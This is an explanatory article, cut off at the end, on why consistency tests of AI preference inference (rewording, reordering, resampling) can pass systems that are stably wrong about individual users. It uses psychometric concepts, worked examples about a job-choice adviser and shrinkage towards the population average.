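# Stable but wrong: why consistency tests miss systematic errors in inferred user preferences

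## Preference inference, consistency tests and the difference between reliability and validity

Preference inference means estimating what a particular person values or would choose from what they have said, done or disclosed. AI systems that advise people or act for them need it because few users spell out their values in full. Testers often check whether an estimate stays the same when they reword the question or reorder the options. An estimate can pass these tests and still be wrong about the person.

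In a hypothetical case, Mara has two job offers: one pays considerably more, and the other leaves her evenings and Fridays free. She asks an AI adviser which to accept. The adviser must estimate how much she values free time over salary, on a scale from 0 (only the money counts) to 100 (only the time counts). Mara's true value is 80, but the adviser estimates 41, close to the population average of 40. A tester then rewords the question, swaps the order of the offers, asks for the answer in a different format and repeats the exercise the next morning, getting estimates of 39, 40, 42 and 40. The adviser recommends the better-paid job, which would be reasonable advice for someone near the average but is bad advice for Mara. The tester can't detect the error from these results because they include only the adviser's estimates and no data from Mara.

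### Where systems infer preferences, and from what

Chat assistants with a memory are probably the most familiar example. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a help page for ChatGPT, distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked the assistant to remember from information that the assistant draws from past chats. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, that remark may shape a later answer about lunch. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled memories from many conversations at once. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a newer version of that process, sorts preferences into instructions about how to respond, personal preferences and constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, where the remark "I live near San Francisco" should lead to local suggestions. The assistant has little to infer when a user says they are vegetarian, but it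 has to infer implicit preferences entirely.

Google's Gemini assistant can draw on more of a user's records through an optional feature that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). When a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, the model looks up the trip in recent emails and checks past restaurant reservations for signs of the user's taste (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Both sources describe how this can go wrong. A receipt for heavy metal tickets may lead Gemini to suggest more such concerts, even though the user bought the tickets as a present for a brother. Hundreds of photos from a golf course may lead it to conclude that the user loves golf, even though the user is only there for a son.

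Inferences about a user can stay close to the recorded text or go well beyond it. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, argues that a stored history is not yet a representation of the user, and that the assistant should hold beliefs about the user's present preferences and circumstances and revise them with each new interaction. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives an example of how much a single request can reveal. A user asks for snack ideas and mentions that their mother has been urging them to cut back on sugar ever since her doctor put her on metformin, a diabetes drug. A perceptive reader can infer a family history of diabetes on the mother's side, whereas a bare request for low-sugar recipes would show only that the user watches their sugar intake. *MemBubble* (2026) sets a stricter limit in its instructions for extracting memories. A model may record an implicit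 trait only if a verbatim quotation from the user supports it, and it should ignore passing moods and one-off tasks.

Recommender systems, which suggest products, films or music, rely mainly on users' behaviour. Amazon's overview of its shopping tools describes a feature that picks one product for a shopper who has looked at several similar ones. In its example, a shopper looking for a tent has browsed cold-weather sleeping bags and large camping stoves and bought hiking boots for children. The system may recommend an all-season tent for four, even though the shopper has never mentioned a family or a winter trip.

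A wrong estimate of a user's preferences matters more when an agent both chooses and pays for the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service in November 2026 that lets agents complete purchases, with the user approving each one. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users later to hand over whole purchases within limits they set beforehand, such as a spending cap or a type of goods. Users who approve each purchase can reject an item that the agent chose by misjudging what they wanted. They lose that chance when they approve purchases in advance. A spending cap limits how much money a mistake can cost, but it does not bring the agent's choice any closer to what the user wanted.

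A digital twin is a language model that gets one real person's data, such as past survey answers, and has to answer new questions as that person would. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of language models in psychological research, discusses the wider practice of human simulation, in which researchers test how closely a model's answers match human data from a given population or experiment. Matching one person is a harder standard, because a model could reproduce the spread of answers in a whole country and still assign most of those answers to the wrong people.

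### The usual consistency tests

A consistency test checks whether a system's output stays the same when the wording, order, format or random sampling changes but the meaning does not. Five forms are common, and testers often combine them.

The simplest consistency test is the paraphrase. The tester asks the system how much Mara values free time over salary, then how much weight she gives to leisure relative to pay, and compares the two estimates. Paraphrases need careful wording. "How much salary would Mara give up for a free Friday?" is a question about a price, so a system could rightly answer it differently, even though it looks like the same question.

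To test whether option order affects the recommendation, the tester asks the question twice, listing the well-paid job first and then second. If the recommendation changes, the order of the offers rather than Mara's values decided it.

Format tests change the labels on the offers or the form of the answer. The offers might be labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", or the system might have to answer on a five-point scale or in a sentence. The tester must decide beforehand which answers count as the same. For example, 40 out of 100 falls between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a system could answer either 2 or 3 without having changed its estimate.

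In repeated sampling, the tester runs the same prompt several times, say twenty, and looks at the spread of the answers. The answers can differ because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. The same prompt can therefore yield 40 on the first run and 46 on the second. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token and the runs agree almost perfectly, but Lin warns that the conditions with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use.

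The last form adds irrelevant text. The tester mentions that Mara's interview fell on a rainy Tuesday, or that the firm has a fish tank in its lobby, and expects the estimate to stay the same. The tester has to judge what is irrelevant. A long commute or two small children may well affect how much Mara values her time, and if the tester treated them as irrelevant, a system that ignored this evidence would pass the test.

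These checks have older counterparts in psychological testing. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) matches repeated runs of one prompt to test–retest reliability, the agreement between two sittings of the same test. It matches reworded prompts, changed option labels and changed response formats to parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. The match is imperfect. A person's second answer may differ because of mood or fatigue, while a model's may differ because of random sampling or an unannounced update by the developer.

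All five tests compare the system's outputs with each other. They measure repeatability, which is how little the inference for one person varies across such changes. A tester can run them overnight without contacting any users, which is presumably a good part of their appeal.

### Reliability and validity

In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities, attitudes and traits, reliability and validity are separate properties of a measurement. Reliability is freedom from random error. Test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error, and the reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores between people that is not random error. It runs from 0, where the differences between people's scores are all random error, to 1, where none of them are. Validity is how well a measurement captures what the tester set out to measure. In preference inference,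 this means how closely the inferred preference matches the preference it is meant to capture.

A bathroom scale that consistently reads five kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. If a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times, it shows 75 each time. Repeating the measurement or moving the scale to another room will not reveal the error, but weighing an object of known weight will, because that weight was established independently of the scale.

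Lin's second example, a clinical thermometer, is closer to Mara's adviser. Its range is roughly 95 to 107°F, so in boiling water it goes to the top of the range and stays there. The reading is stable but carries almost no information about the water's temperature. The bathroom scale still gives a higher reading for a heavier person, and anyone who knows about the extra five kilograms can subtract them. An adviser that returns 40 for every user isn't responding to the user at all, so no subtraction will recover Mara's 80.

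Several writers on language models distinguish reliability from validity in the same way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges of other models' output, treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Lin writes that scores may be "reproducible yet invalid". Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, note that a model scoring policy documents for the attitudes behind them can give nearly identical judgements run after run while systematically measuring some other feature of the text.

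Reliability sets an upper limit on validity, because the correlation between a measure and what it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.40, as in Lin's example, the correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if the outcome is measured without error. Reliability guarantees no minimum validity, so a measure with a coefficient of 1 can still have a correlation of zero, as a flawless measurement of shoe size would if used to predict political views.

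The reliability coefficient and repeatability can also differ. If an adviser returns exactly 40 for every user under every rewording, its repeatability is perfect, but its reliability coefficient is undefined, because the coefficient is a share of the variance in scores and these scores do not vary. A consistency test on Mara's case alone would show only the perfect repeatability.

Validity also depends on how a number is used. Lin, following the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, an interpretation that evidence must support. The adviser's 40 is accurate for the population, but it becomes an error when the adviser presents it as a statement about Mara. To detect that error, a tester needs individual ground truth, meaning the person's own answers or choices, collected separately and withheld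 from the system. In the invented case, Mara's value is given as 80. A real Mara might answer 76 one week and 85 the next, so a tester would also have to allow for noise in her answers, but noise of that size would not bring them close to 40.

### Three errors that survive rewording

A systematic misinference is an error in the inferred preference that recurs in the same direction no matter how the tester asks the question. Three kinds matter most for systems that infer preferences.

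The first is projecting the population average. The adviser returns about 40 for Mara because that is the population average. Users near the average get good estimates, but the error grows with a user's distance from it, so a developer who looks only at typical users may miss the problem.

A system can also project a group stereotype. Suppose Mara's profile lists her as a 29-year-old consultant in finance, and the adviser returns 25 because it associates such people with ambition and money. If the profile had described a mother of two in a part-time job, the estimate might have been 70. The estimates look personal because they differ between users, but they depend only on the group. Rewording the question leaves the profile unchanged, so the same stereotype shapes every answer. Even an accurate figure for the group would misjudge its atypical users, whose preferences lie far from the average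 of the population or of their own demographic group.

The remaining error is projecting the model default, the answer a model gives when it is told nothing about the user. Suppose the adviser returns 60 for an unnamed person with no history. If it also returns 60 for Mara after processing a year of her conversations, the conversations have probably made no difference. The default may differ from the population average because it comes from the model's training rather than from population data. When the two are equal, it is impossible to tell from a single estimate which one produced it. Lin attributes such stable tendencies partly to training text that overrepresents majority views and stereotypes.

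The golf photos in Woodward's example lead to another stable error. They concern the right person, but the system misreads them, and the same photos will still be in the album when someone rephrases the question. Google's remedy is for the user to correct the assistant, which works only if the user notices the mistake. Venkatachary concedes that the system sometimes misses such corrections and may suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said that they don't usually eat steak.

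Consistency tests are still useful for detecting unreliable estimates. If the adviser's estimate for Mara jumped from 20 to 75 when the two offers changed places, at least one of those numbers would be badly wrong, and nobody should rely on a single answer from such a system. Failing a consistency test therefore counts against an inference, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* sensibly puts the check for reliability before the check for validity. Passing one shows that wording, order, format and chance have little influence on the estimate. It does not rule out errors that come from relying on the average, the stereotype or the default, because none of these depends on how the tester phrases the question.

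An adviser that fails a consistency test can still be more accurate than one that passes. An adviser whose estimates for Mara varied between 70 and 90 would be less consistent than the one that keeps returning 40, but every one of its estimates would be closer to what she wants.

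## What a consistency test can and cannot measure

An adviser's error has two parts, and a consistency test measures only one of them.

### Bias and variance across wordings

Let t(u) stand for the true preference of user u, and y(u, p) for the system's estimate for that user under wording p. "Wording" here also covers option order, answer format and random sampling. The estimate is a sum of three terms:

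y(u, p) = t(u) + b(u) + e(u, p)

The bias b(u) is the part of the error that all the wordings share, and it equals the average estimate over the wordings minus the true value. The wording error e(u, p) is the rest of the error under one particular wording, so it averages zero over the wordings.

Under wording p, the system misses the true value by b(u) + e(u, p). The square of this miss is b(u)² + 2b(u)e(u, p) + e(u, p)². In the average over wordings the middle term vanishes, because b(u) stays constant while e(u, p) averages zero. What remains is:

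mean squared error = b(u)² + variance across wordings

A consistency test subtracts one estimate for a user from another. Both estimates contain the same t(u) and b(u), so these cancel and leave only the difference between the two wording errors. For two wordings drawn at random, the square of that difference is on average twice the variance across wordings. Using more wordings makes the estimate of that variance more precise but gives no information about the bias, b(u).

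Which errors count as bias depends on what the tester varies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a language model judging pairs of answers would get a perfect score for test–retest reliability if it always picked the one shown first. Two of the 21 judges they examined gave very stable verdicts but strongly preferred one position. This preference is part of the bias if the tester only repeats the prompt, but if the tester also swaps the order of the answers, it becomes part of the wording error and the test detects it.

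A consistency test that uses a narrow set of paraphrases can make a system look more consistent than it is. Lin notes that models may answer familiar personality questionnaires coherently but lose that coherence when the prompts are phrased in unfamiliar ways.

### Two systems for Mara

Suppose two systems each estimate how much Mara values free time over salary, under the same five wordings. Her true value is 80.

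| | Estimates | Mean | Variance | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 41, 40, 39, 40, 40 | 40 | 0.4 | −40 | 1,600.4 |
| System B | 60, 95, 75, 100, 70 | 80 | 230 | 0 | 230 |

System A's estimates differ from their mean by 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, so the variance is 2/5, or 0.4. Its squared bias is 1,600. System B's estimates differ from their mean by −20, 15, −5, 20 and −10. The squares of these differences add up to 1,150, so the variance is 1,150/5, or 230. Its squared bias is 0.

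A tester who tolerates a spread of, say, ten points would pass System A and fail System B. Yet B's worst estimate misses Mara's value by 20 points and A's best estimate misses it by 39. If the adviser recommends the job with free Fridays whenever the estimate is above 50, System B leads to the right recommendation under all five wordings and System A under none. (A tester who compared only the recommendations would pass both systems.)

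Noise of this kind is also fairly easy to reduce. A developer can ask the question in n independent wordings and average the results, which divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. With five wordings, the expected squared error of a system like B falls from 230 to 46, while A's stays at about 1,600.

System A is still better for some users. For a user whose true value is 42, its mean squared error is only 4.4, while System B's is still 230 if B is equally noisy for all users. Suppose true values in the population average 40 with a standard deviation of s. System A's mean squared error, averaged over users, is then s² + 0.4, which is below 230 as long as s is less than about 15. Choosing between the systems therefore requires data from people on how much their true values differ.

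Both kinds of error occur in measured data. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), language models and human raters both graded answers on several attributes. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated empathy an average of 0.816 points higher than the humans did. The models' average bias was smaller for safety and relevance, roughly 0.18 to 0.39 points, but their ratings were so unreliable that correcting the bias would not have been enough.

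### Repeatability and differences between users

The variance across wordings describes repeatability for one user. The reliability coefficient compares it with how much the system's estimates differ from one user to the next:

reliability coefficient = variance between users / (variance between users + variance across wordings)

Here "variance between users" means the variance of each user's average estimate. If System A returns about 40 for everybody, that variance is zero and so is the coefficient, although the estimates barely change when the tester rewords the question. A reliability study with many users and several wordings for each would therefore reveal the problem. The usual consistency test would miss it because it measures only whether each user's estimate changes, without comparing users.

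Psychologists face a similar problem with laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. The effect is easy to reproduce even in small samples, but as *Reliability and statistical power* explains, its test–retest reliability is often low. Researchers favour tasks that produce the effect in nearly everyone, and results on such tasks tend to vary little between people. *The reliability paradox* reports low reliabilities for measures of attention and cognitive control, and stresses that the tasks can still be valid for demonstrating an effect. However, low reliability makes them poor tools for telling people apart, which a preference-inferring system has to do.

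A system that projects group stereotypes can do well on both measures. Suppose System C estimates about 25 for finance consultants and about 70 for parents in part-time jobs, with a variance of 4 across wordings. A tester tries it on Mara, a consultant whose true value is 80, another consultant with a value of 20, and two parents with values of 30 and 70. The variance between users is 506.25, because each estimate lies 22.5 points from the overall mean of 47.5. The reliability coefficient is therefore 506.25/510.25, or 0.99. But the estimates have zero correlation with the true values, because the consultants and the parents both average 50. Real stereotypes may well be partly accurate, which would raise the correlation above zero, but the reliability coefficient would still be 0.99.

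The coefficient also depends on the sample. *Are we capturing individual differences?*, a study of tasks that measure social abilities, makes this point and recommends measuring reliability afresh in each study. In Zhu's (2026) *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a marker that made no mistakes would have scored practically the same. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

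Systematic errors can even raise such a coefficient. The model's mistakes clustered within particular questions and answers, and the observed coefficient was 0.5223. When Zhu spread mistakes independently across the verdicts at the same rates, the coefficient averaged 0.470. Zhu needed the correct verdicts to find that almost all the errors were in one direction. The model accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present.

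### The upper limit on validity

The limit that a system's reliability sets on its validity is lower still when people's own answers also contain random error. If the errors in the estimates are unrelated to those in the answers, then:

correlation between estimates and answers ≤ √(reliability of estimates × reliability of answers)

The observed correlation equals the correlation between the error-free scores multiplied by this square root. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root.

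If a system is as noisy as System B for every user, with a variance of 230 across wordings, and has a variance of 400 between users, its reliability coefficient is 400/630, or about 0.63. If the reliability of people's answers is 0.80, the correlation between the system's estimates and those answers can be at most 0.71. Averaging over five wordings raises the system's coefficient to about 0.90 and the limit to 0.85. Consistency is necessary in the sense that estimates can't closely follow the differences between users when wording noise is large compared with those differences.

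A system's answers can correlate with the truth only if its reliability coefficient is above zero, and a small spread of answers for a single user does not guarantee that. System A has almost no spread, but its coefficient is zero, so its highest possible correlation with the truth is also zero. System C has a coefficient of 0.99 and could have a correlation as high as about 0.89, but its actual correlation is zero.

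Researchers also use the formula in reverse to estimate how strong a correlation would be without random error. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tests whether models' estimates follow the differences between societies in how acceptable people find everyday behaviour. For each scenario, it divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It separately reports how far the model's ratings are above or below people's on average. Even after this correction, a correlation can't show that offset, because adding ten points to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged.

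### Agreement between different methods

Rewording a question leaves most of the measuring procedure unchanged. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. The paper treats reliability and validity as regions on a continuum, since methods can be more or less independent.

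Asking the same model five paraphrases of a question, with the same user profile, mostly tests reliability. Asking a second language model is a somewhat different method, but if that model was trained on much the same text, it may well share the first one's stereotypes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the inferred preference is correct. Mara's own choice between two real job offers is a far more independent measure.

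Convergent validity is agreement between independent measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not agree too much. One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of a classmate more than courtesy. Campbell and Fiske use the term "method variance" for variation that comes from the measurement procedure rather than the trait.

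Preference inference can have the same fault. An adviser might estimate Mara's love of free time, tolerance for risk and interest in travel all from the line in her profile that lists her as a finance consultant. If it did this for many users, the three estimates would rise and fall together. A tester can see this correlation in the system's outputs alone, so it is a useful warning sign, but people's real preferences may be correlated too. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs a separate measure of each preference. If the system's estimates of how much people value free time correlate more strongly with its estimates of their risk tolerance than with their own answers about free time, the estimates probably reflect the profile more than the preference.

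### What a system earns by knowing the average

Even agreement with people's own answers can mislead, because people resemble each other. In the early 1950s, psychologists measured "empathy" by asking one person, the judge, to fill in a questionnaire as another person would. They then counted how closely the predictions matched. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded his better-known article of 1955, showed that such a score mixes several different abilities. He split the squared error into four components:

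- Elevation is the error in the overall level of the predictions, averaged over all people and questions.
- Differential elevation is the error in predicting which people give higher or lower answers overall.
- Stereotype accuracy is the error in predicting which questions get higher or lower answers on average.
- Differential accuracy is the error in predicting how a person's answer to one question departs from what their overall level and the average answer would suggest.

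All four are errors, even though two of the names suggest otherwise, so smaller figures are better. "Stereotype" here means a picture of people in general, whether or not it is fair to any group.

This example shows what a system gains by projecting the average. Three people answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The item mean is the average human answer to one question.

| | Free time over salary | Job security over interesting work |
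|---|---|---|
| Mara | 80 | 50 |
| Jonas | 35 | 65 |
| Priya | 5 | 65 |
| Item mean | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a system predicts 40 and 60 for all three people. Its squared errors add up to 1,700 for Mara, 50 for Jonas and 1,250 for Priya, an average of 1,000 per person. Elevation adds nothing to this average because the overall level of the predictions is right, and stereotype accuracy adds nothing because both item means are right. Differential elevation accounts for 300, because the three people's own averages are 65, 50 and 35 but the system's predictions average 50 for each. The remaining 700 comes from differential accuracy.

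A system that answered 50 to everything would have an average error of 1,200. Answering with each item's mean instead would reduce that error by 200, entirely through stereotype accuracy, and would require no knowledge of Mara, Jonas or Priya. For preferences like these, differential accuracy matters most. Differential elevation means little here because a high score for free time and a high score for job security have nothing obvious in common. Cronbach advises ignoring elevation where it reflects only a habit of using one part of the scale.

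Predicting the mean answer to each item for everyone can score well on real questionnaires. In one comparison in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), this method scored 75.56 for accuracy, ahead of a language model's 72.65. Knowledge of averages is also easy to acquire. Cronbach cites an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of an ability test. The poorest judges' estimates correlated with the true difficulties at 0.56. After the experimenters told them the difficulty of a few items, the correlation rose to 0.73, the same as the best judges achieved without help.

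Typical people are easy to predict even without insight into them. Cronbach discusses a finding that accurate judges were themselves easy to judge. He remarks that someone who uses the scale in a typical way would be easier to predict, even for a judge who had never met them. Jonas is such a person, with answers within five points of both item means.

Later research on first impressions uses two simpler terms. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as correctly perceiving how a person resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as correctly perceiving how they differ from the average person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates the two because most people resemble the average to some degree, so a perceiver could describe a stranger fairly well from general knowledge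 of what people are like.

*Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, separates the two by subtracting the sample's average profile from each person's profile. In the example, this gives Mara a distinctive profile of +40 and −10, Jonas one of −5 and +5, and Priya one of −35 and +5. The average-projecting system's predictions become 0 and 0 for everyone, so all of its accuracy is normative.

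How a tester computes a correlation matters for the same reason. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes trait accuracy, which compares different people on one trait, from profile accuracy, which compares different traits within one person. System A's constant prediction of 40 has no trait accuracy because it cannot rank Mara against Jonas, but a system that makes this prediction could still have respectable profile accuracy. Predicting 40 for one answer and 60 for the other gives the right order for Jonas and Priya and the wrong order only for Mara.

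Exaggerating the differences between people can increase a system's error. Cronbach shows that squared error is smallest when the spread of the predictions equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation between predictions and truth. Suppose people's values have a standard deviation of 20 and a system's predictions correlate with them at 0.40. If the predictions also have a standard deviation of 20, the mean squared error, leaving aside any error in the overall level, is 400 + 400 − 2 × 20 × 20 × 0.40, or 480. Predicting the average for everyone reduces the error to 400, and predictions with the best standard deviation, 8, reduce it to 336.

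Cronbach concluded that a judge with inadequate cues should treat people as if they were very nearly alike. This is sound advice for minimising average error, so a low average error is poor evidence that a system has learned anything about a particular person.

Cronbach's data contain an early case of a reliable score that measured the wrong thing. Eight candidates for interviewer jobs interviewed each other and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Differential accuracy was reliable across questions, with a coefficient of 0.73, so some judges did consistently better than others. This consistency came mostly from how strongly each judge tended to differentiate between people, which had a coefficient of 0.79. The ability to tell who would score higher than whom had a coefficient of 0.18. Cronbach says that with eight people these figures are only illustrative, but a researcher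 who had seen just the 0.73 might easily have concluded that some judges had a stable talent for understanding others.

### How far a pass should change a tester's mind

Passing a consistency test is still evidence that an inference is right, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. In a hypothetical example, suppose that before testing, a tester thinks a system's inference about a user has a 40% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being erratically wrong and a 30% chance of being steadily wrong. Suppose also that right and steadily wrong inferences both pass the test 95% of the time, and erratically wrong ones pass 10% of the time.

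| | Before the test | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.55 |
| Erratically wrong | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| Steadily wrong | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.695, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that the inference is right rises from 0.40 to 0.55, entirely because an erratic error has become unlikely. The odds that it is right rather than steadily wrong stay at 4 to 3, because both kinds of inference pass the test equally often.

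More tests of the same kind soon stop helping. Even if the system passes a hundred of them, the chance that its inference is right can't rise above 4/7, or about 0.57. A failure is much more informative, because it raises the chance of an erratic error from 0.30 to about 0.89 and lowers the chance that the inference is right to about 0.07.

Assuming equal pass rates may even overstate the test's value. A system that ignores what the user has said has fewer inputs that rewording could affect, so it might pass more often than one that responds to the user. If steadily wrong inferences passed 99% of the time and right ones 95%, a pass would slightly lower the odds that an inference was right rather than steadily wrong, from 1.33 to 1 to 1.28 to 1.

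The starting odds should also differ between users. For someone like Mara, whose values are far from the average, a tester might start with a 0.2 chance that the inference is right, a 0.3 chance that it is erratically wrong and a 0.5 chance that it is steadily wrong. A pass then raises the chance that the inference is right to only 0.27, and a steady error is still two and a half times as likely.

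Individual ground truth, such as Mara's own answer, can change these odds. Suppose a right inference matches her answer nine times in ten and a steadily wrong one matches it one time in ten. A match then multiplies the odds that the inference is right rather than steadily wrong by nine, from 4:3 to 12:1.

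## Why systems settle on the average or the stereotype

Steady errors arise partly because a system with little evidence about a user does well, on average, by guessing near the population mean. The evidence it has may also fit several sets of preferences, and its training data usually come from many people who disagreed.

### Shrinkage towards the average

Suppose an adviser has only one cue, or piece of evidence, about how much Mara values free time. She once complained about a colleague who sends emails on Sundays. Taken at face value, the complaint suggests a value of 80. But people who care mainly about money also complain about Sunday emails after a bad week, so the adviser should move only part of the way from the population average of 40 towards 80. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage:

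estimate = w × cue + (1 − w) × average

w = between-person variance / (between-person variance + cue noise variance / number of cues)

When there are several cues, "cue" stands for their mean. The between-person variance measures how much people's true values differ, and the cue noise variance measures how far single cues fall from the true value of the person who gave them. If the errors in the cues average zero and are unrelated to each other, this weighting of the cues and the average gives the smallest possible mean squared error.

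Let the true values have a standard deviation of 15 and the cue noise one of 30, so that the variances are 225 and 900. With one cue, w is 225/(225 + 900), or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40, or 48. More cues that also average 80 bring it closer to Mara's true value:

| Independent cues | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 72 |

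A second independent cue would raise the estimate above 50, the earlier threshold for recommending the job with free Fridays, but rewording the question would not. Even if a tester asks about Mara in sixteen different wordings, the adviser still has only the Sunday complaint, so it will return 48 every time if it applies the formula exactly. A large dataset can also contain few independent cues. The golf-course photos in Google's example all share one error, so hundreds of them provide little more evidence than one.

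Test theory has long used the same formula. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) gives Kelley's 1947 version, which multiplies a person's score by the test's reliability, multiplies the population mean by one minus the reliability, and adds the two products. The weight w is therefore the reliability coefficient of the cues.

Shrinkage is also easy to build into a working system. One baseline in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) predicts a new user's ratings from 24 earlier ones. It predicts each of those 24 ratings from population data, then sums the user's deviations from the predictions and divides by 34 instead of 24. If someone rates everything one point higher than predicted, the baseline raises its later predictions by only 0.71 points. The extra 10 in the divisor has the same role as the ratio of noise variance to between-person variance,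 which is 4 in Mara's case. The researchers chose the 10 by testing on 30 other users.

### The case for guessing near the average

The strong case for shrinkage is that it reduces error across users. With the variances above, an adviser that used its single cue as its estimate would have a mean squared error of 900. Using the average for everyone would reduce this to 225, and combining the cue and the average with the right weights would reduce it to 180. If true values and noise both follow a normal distribution, the adviser would misjudge about 50% of its users by more than 20 points with the cue alone, about 18% with the average alone and about 14% with the combination.

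The estimate of 48 is also correct for most users whose only cue, like Mara's, suggests 80. Their true values average 48, and fewer than one in a hundred has a true value of 80 or more. An adviser that returned 80 for all of them would be right about Mara but wrong about nearly everyone else. Some researchers similarly defend using population averages for patients who cannot speak for themselves.

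Real ratings support this. *PEBS* (2026) used data from 1,394 people to convert the scores of a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, into the ratings each person would give. For 77.3% of them, shrinking the person's conversion towards the population's gave better predictions than fitting it to that person's data alone. Shrinking also reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using a single conversion for everybody, so the individual data still helped.

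Shrinkage lowers error across the population but makes estimates for atypical users less accurate. For people whose true value is 80, the estimates from one cue average 48, which is 32 points too low. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, shows that shrinkage conflicts with some assumptions of classical test theory, and one of the assumptions he examines is that each person's errors average zero. A developer has to choose between low error across the population and estimates that are unbiased for each person.

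The defence assumes that the adviser can't get more evidence, which is often untrue. After one cue, the adviser's best estimate is 48, but by its own figures there is still about a 44% chance that Mara's value is above 50, which would make the better-paid job the wrong recommendation. Although shrinkage justifies the estimate of 48, it doesn't justify recommending a job based on that estimate when the adviser could ask her.

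### Evidence that a system has but does not use

The weight also has to match how much evidence the system has. Suppose Mara's conversations over a year contain sixteen independent cues that average 80. The adviser should now estimate 72. If it still returns 48, it is treating the sixteen cues as one, and if it returns 40, it is ignoring them.

A consistency test can't distinguish justified shrinkage from this neglect. An adviser with one cue and an adviser that uses sixteen cues poorly can both return 48 however the question is worded. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know what evidence each adviser had and how far that evidence should have moved its estimate.

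In a simple enough task, researchers can calculate what an assistant should learn from a user's choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), an assistant repeatedly recommends one of three flights and learns from which flight the user chooses. The ideal assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after every choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. A language model that learns less than the ideal assistant from the same choices is neglecting evidence. The comparison is harder for a real user like Mara, because nobody knows exactly what the starting probabilities should be.

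There is good evidence that language models neglect what users tell them. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), users stated a preference and asked for a recommendation later in the conversation. Every model followed the preferences less often as the conversation grew longer, and recommendations often contradicted something the user had said a few turns earlier. A plain reminder to consider the user's stated preferences worked better than several more elaborate prompts. The reminder added no information about the user, so the models must already have had the evidence they needed. Ordinary paraphrases would not have revealed this problem because they leave out such a reminder. Newer models may well do better.

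*BED-LLM* (2025) found that when researchers put a user's earlier answers into the prompt and asked the model what the user preferred, the model's beliefs were often inconsistent with those answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models that had to work out an opponent's type in strategic games updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but did so less well as the interaction went on.

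Models can also overreact to a cue. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models sometimes over-update in a coin task, making more extreme predictions than the evidence supports. An adviser with this fault might treat the Sunday complaint as if it were sixteen cues and estimate 72. That estimate would be much better for Mara, but the adviser would make the same mistake about every user who complained about a Sunday email, and could do so just as consistently.

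### Shrinkage towards a group

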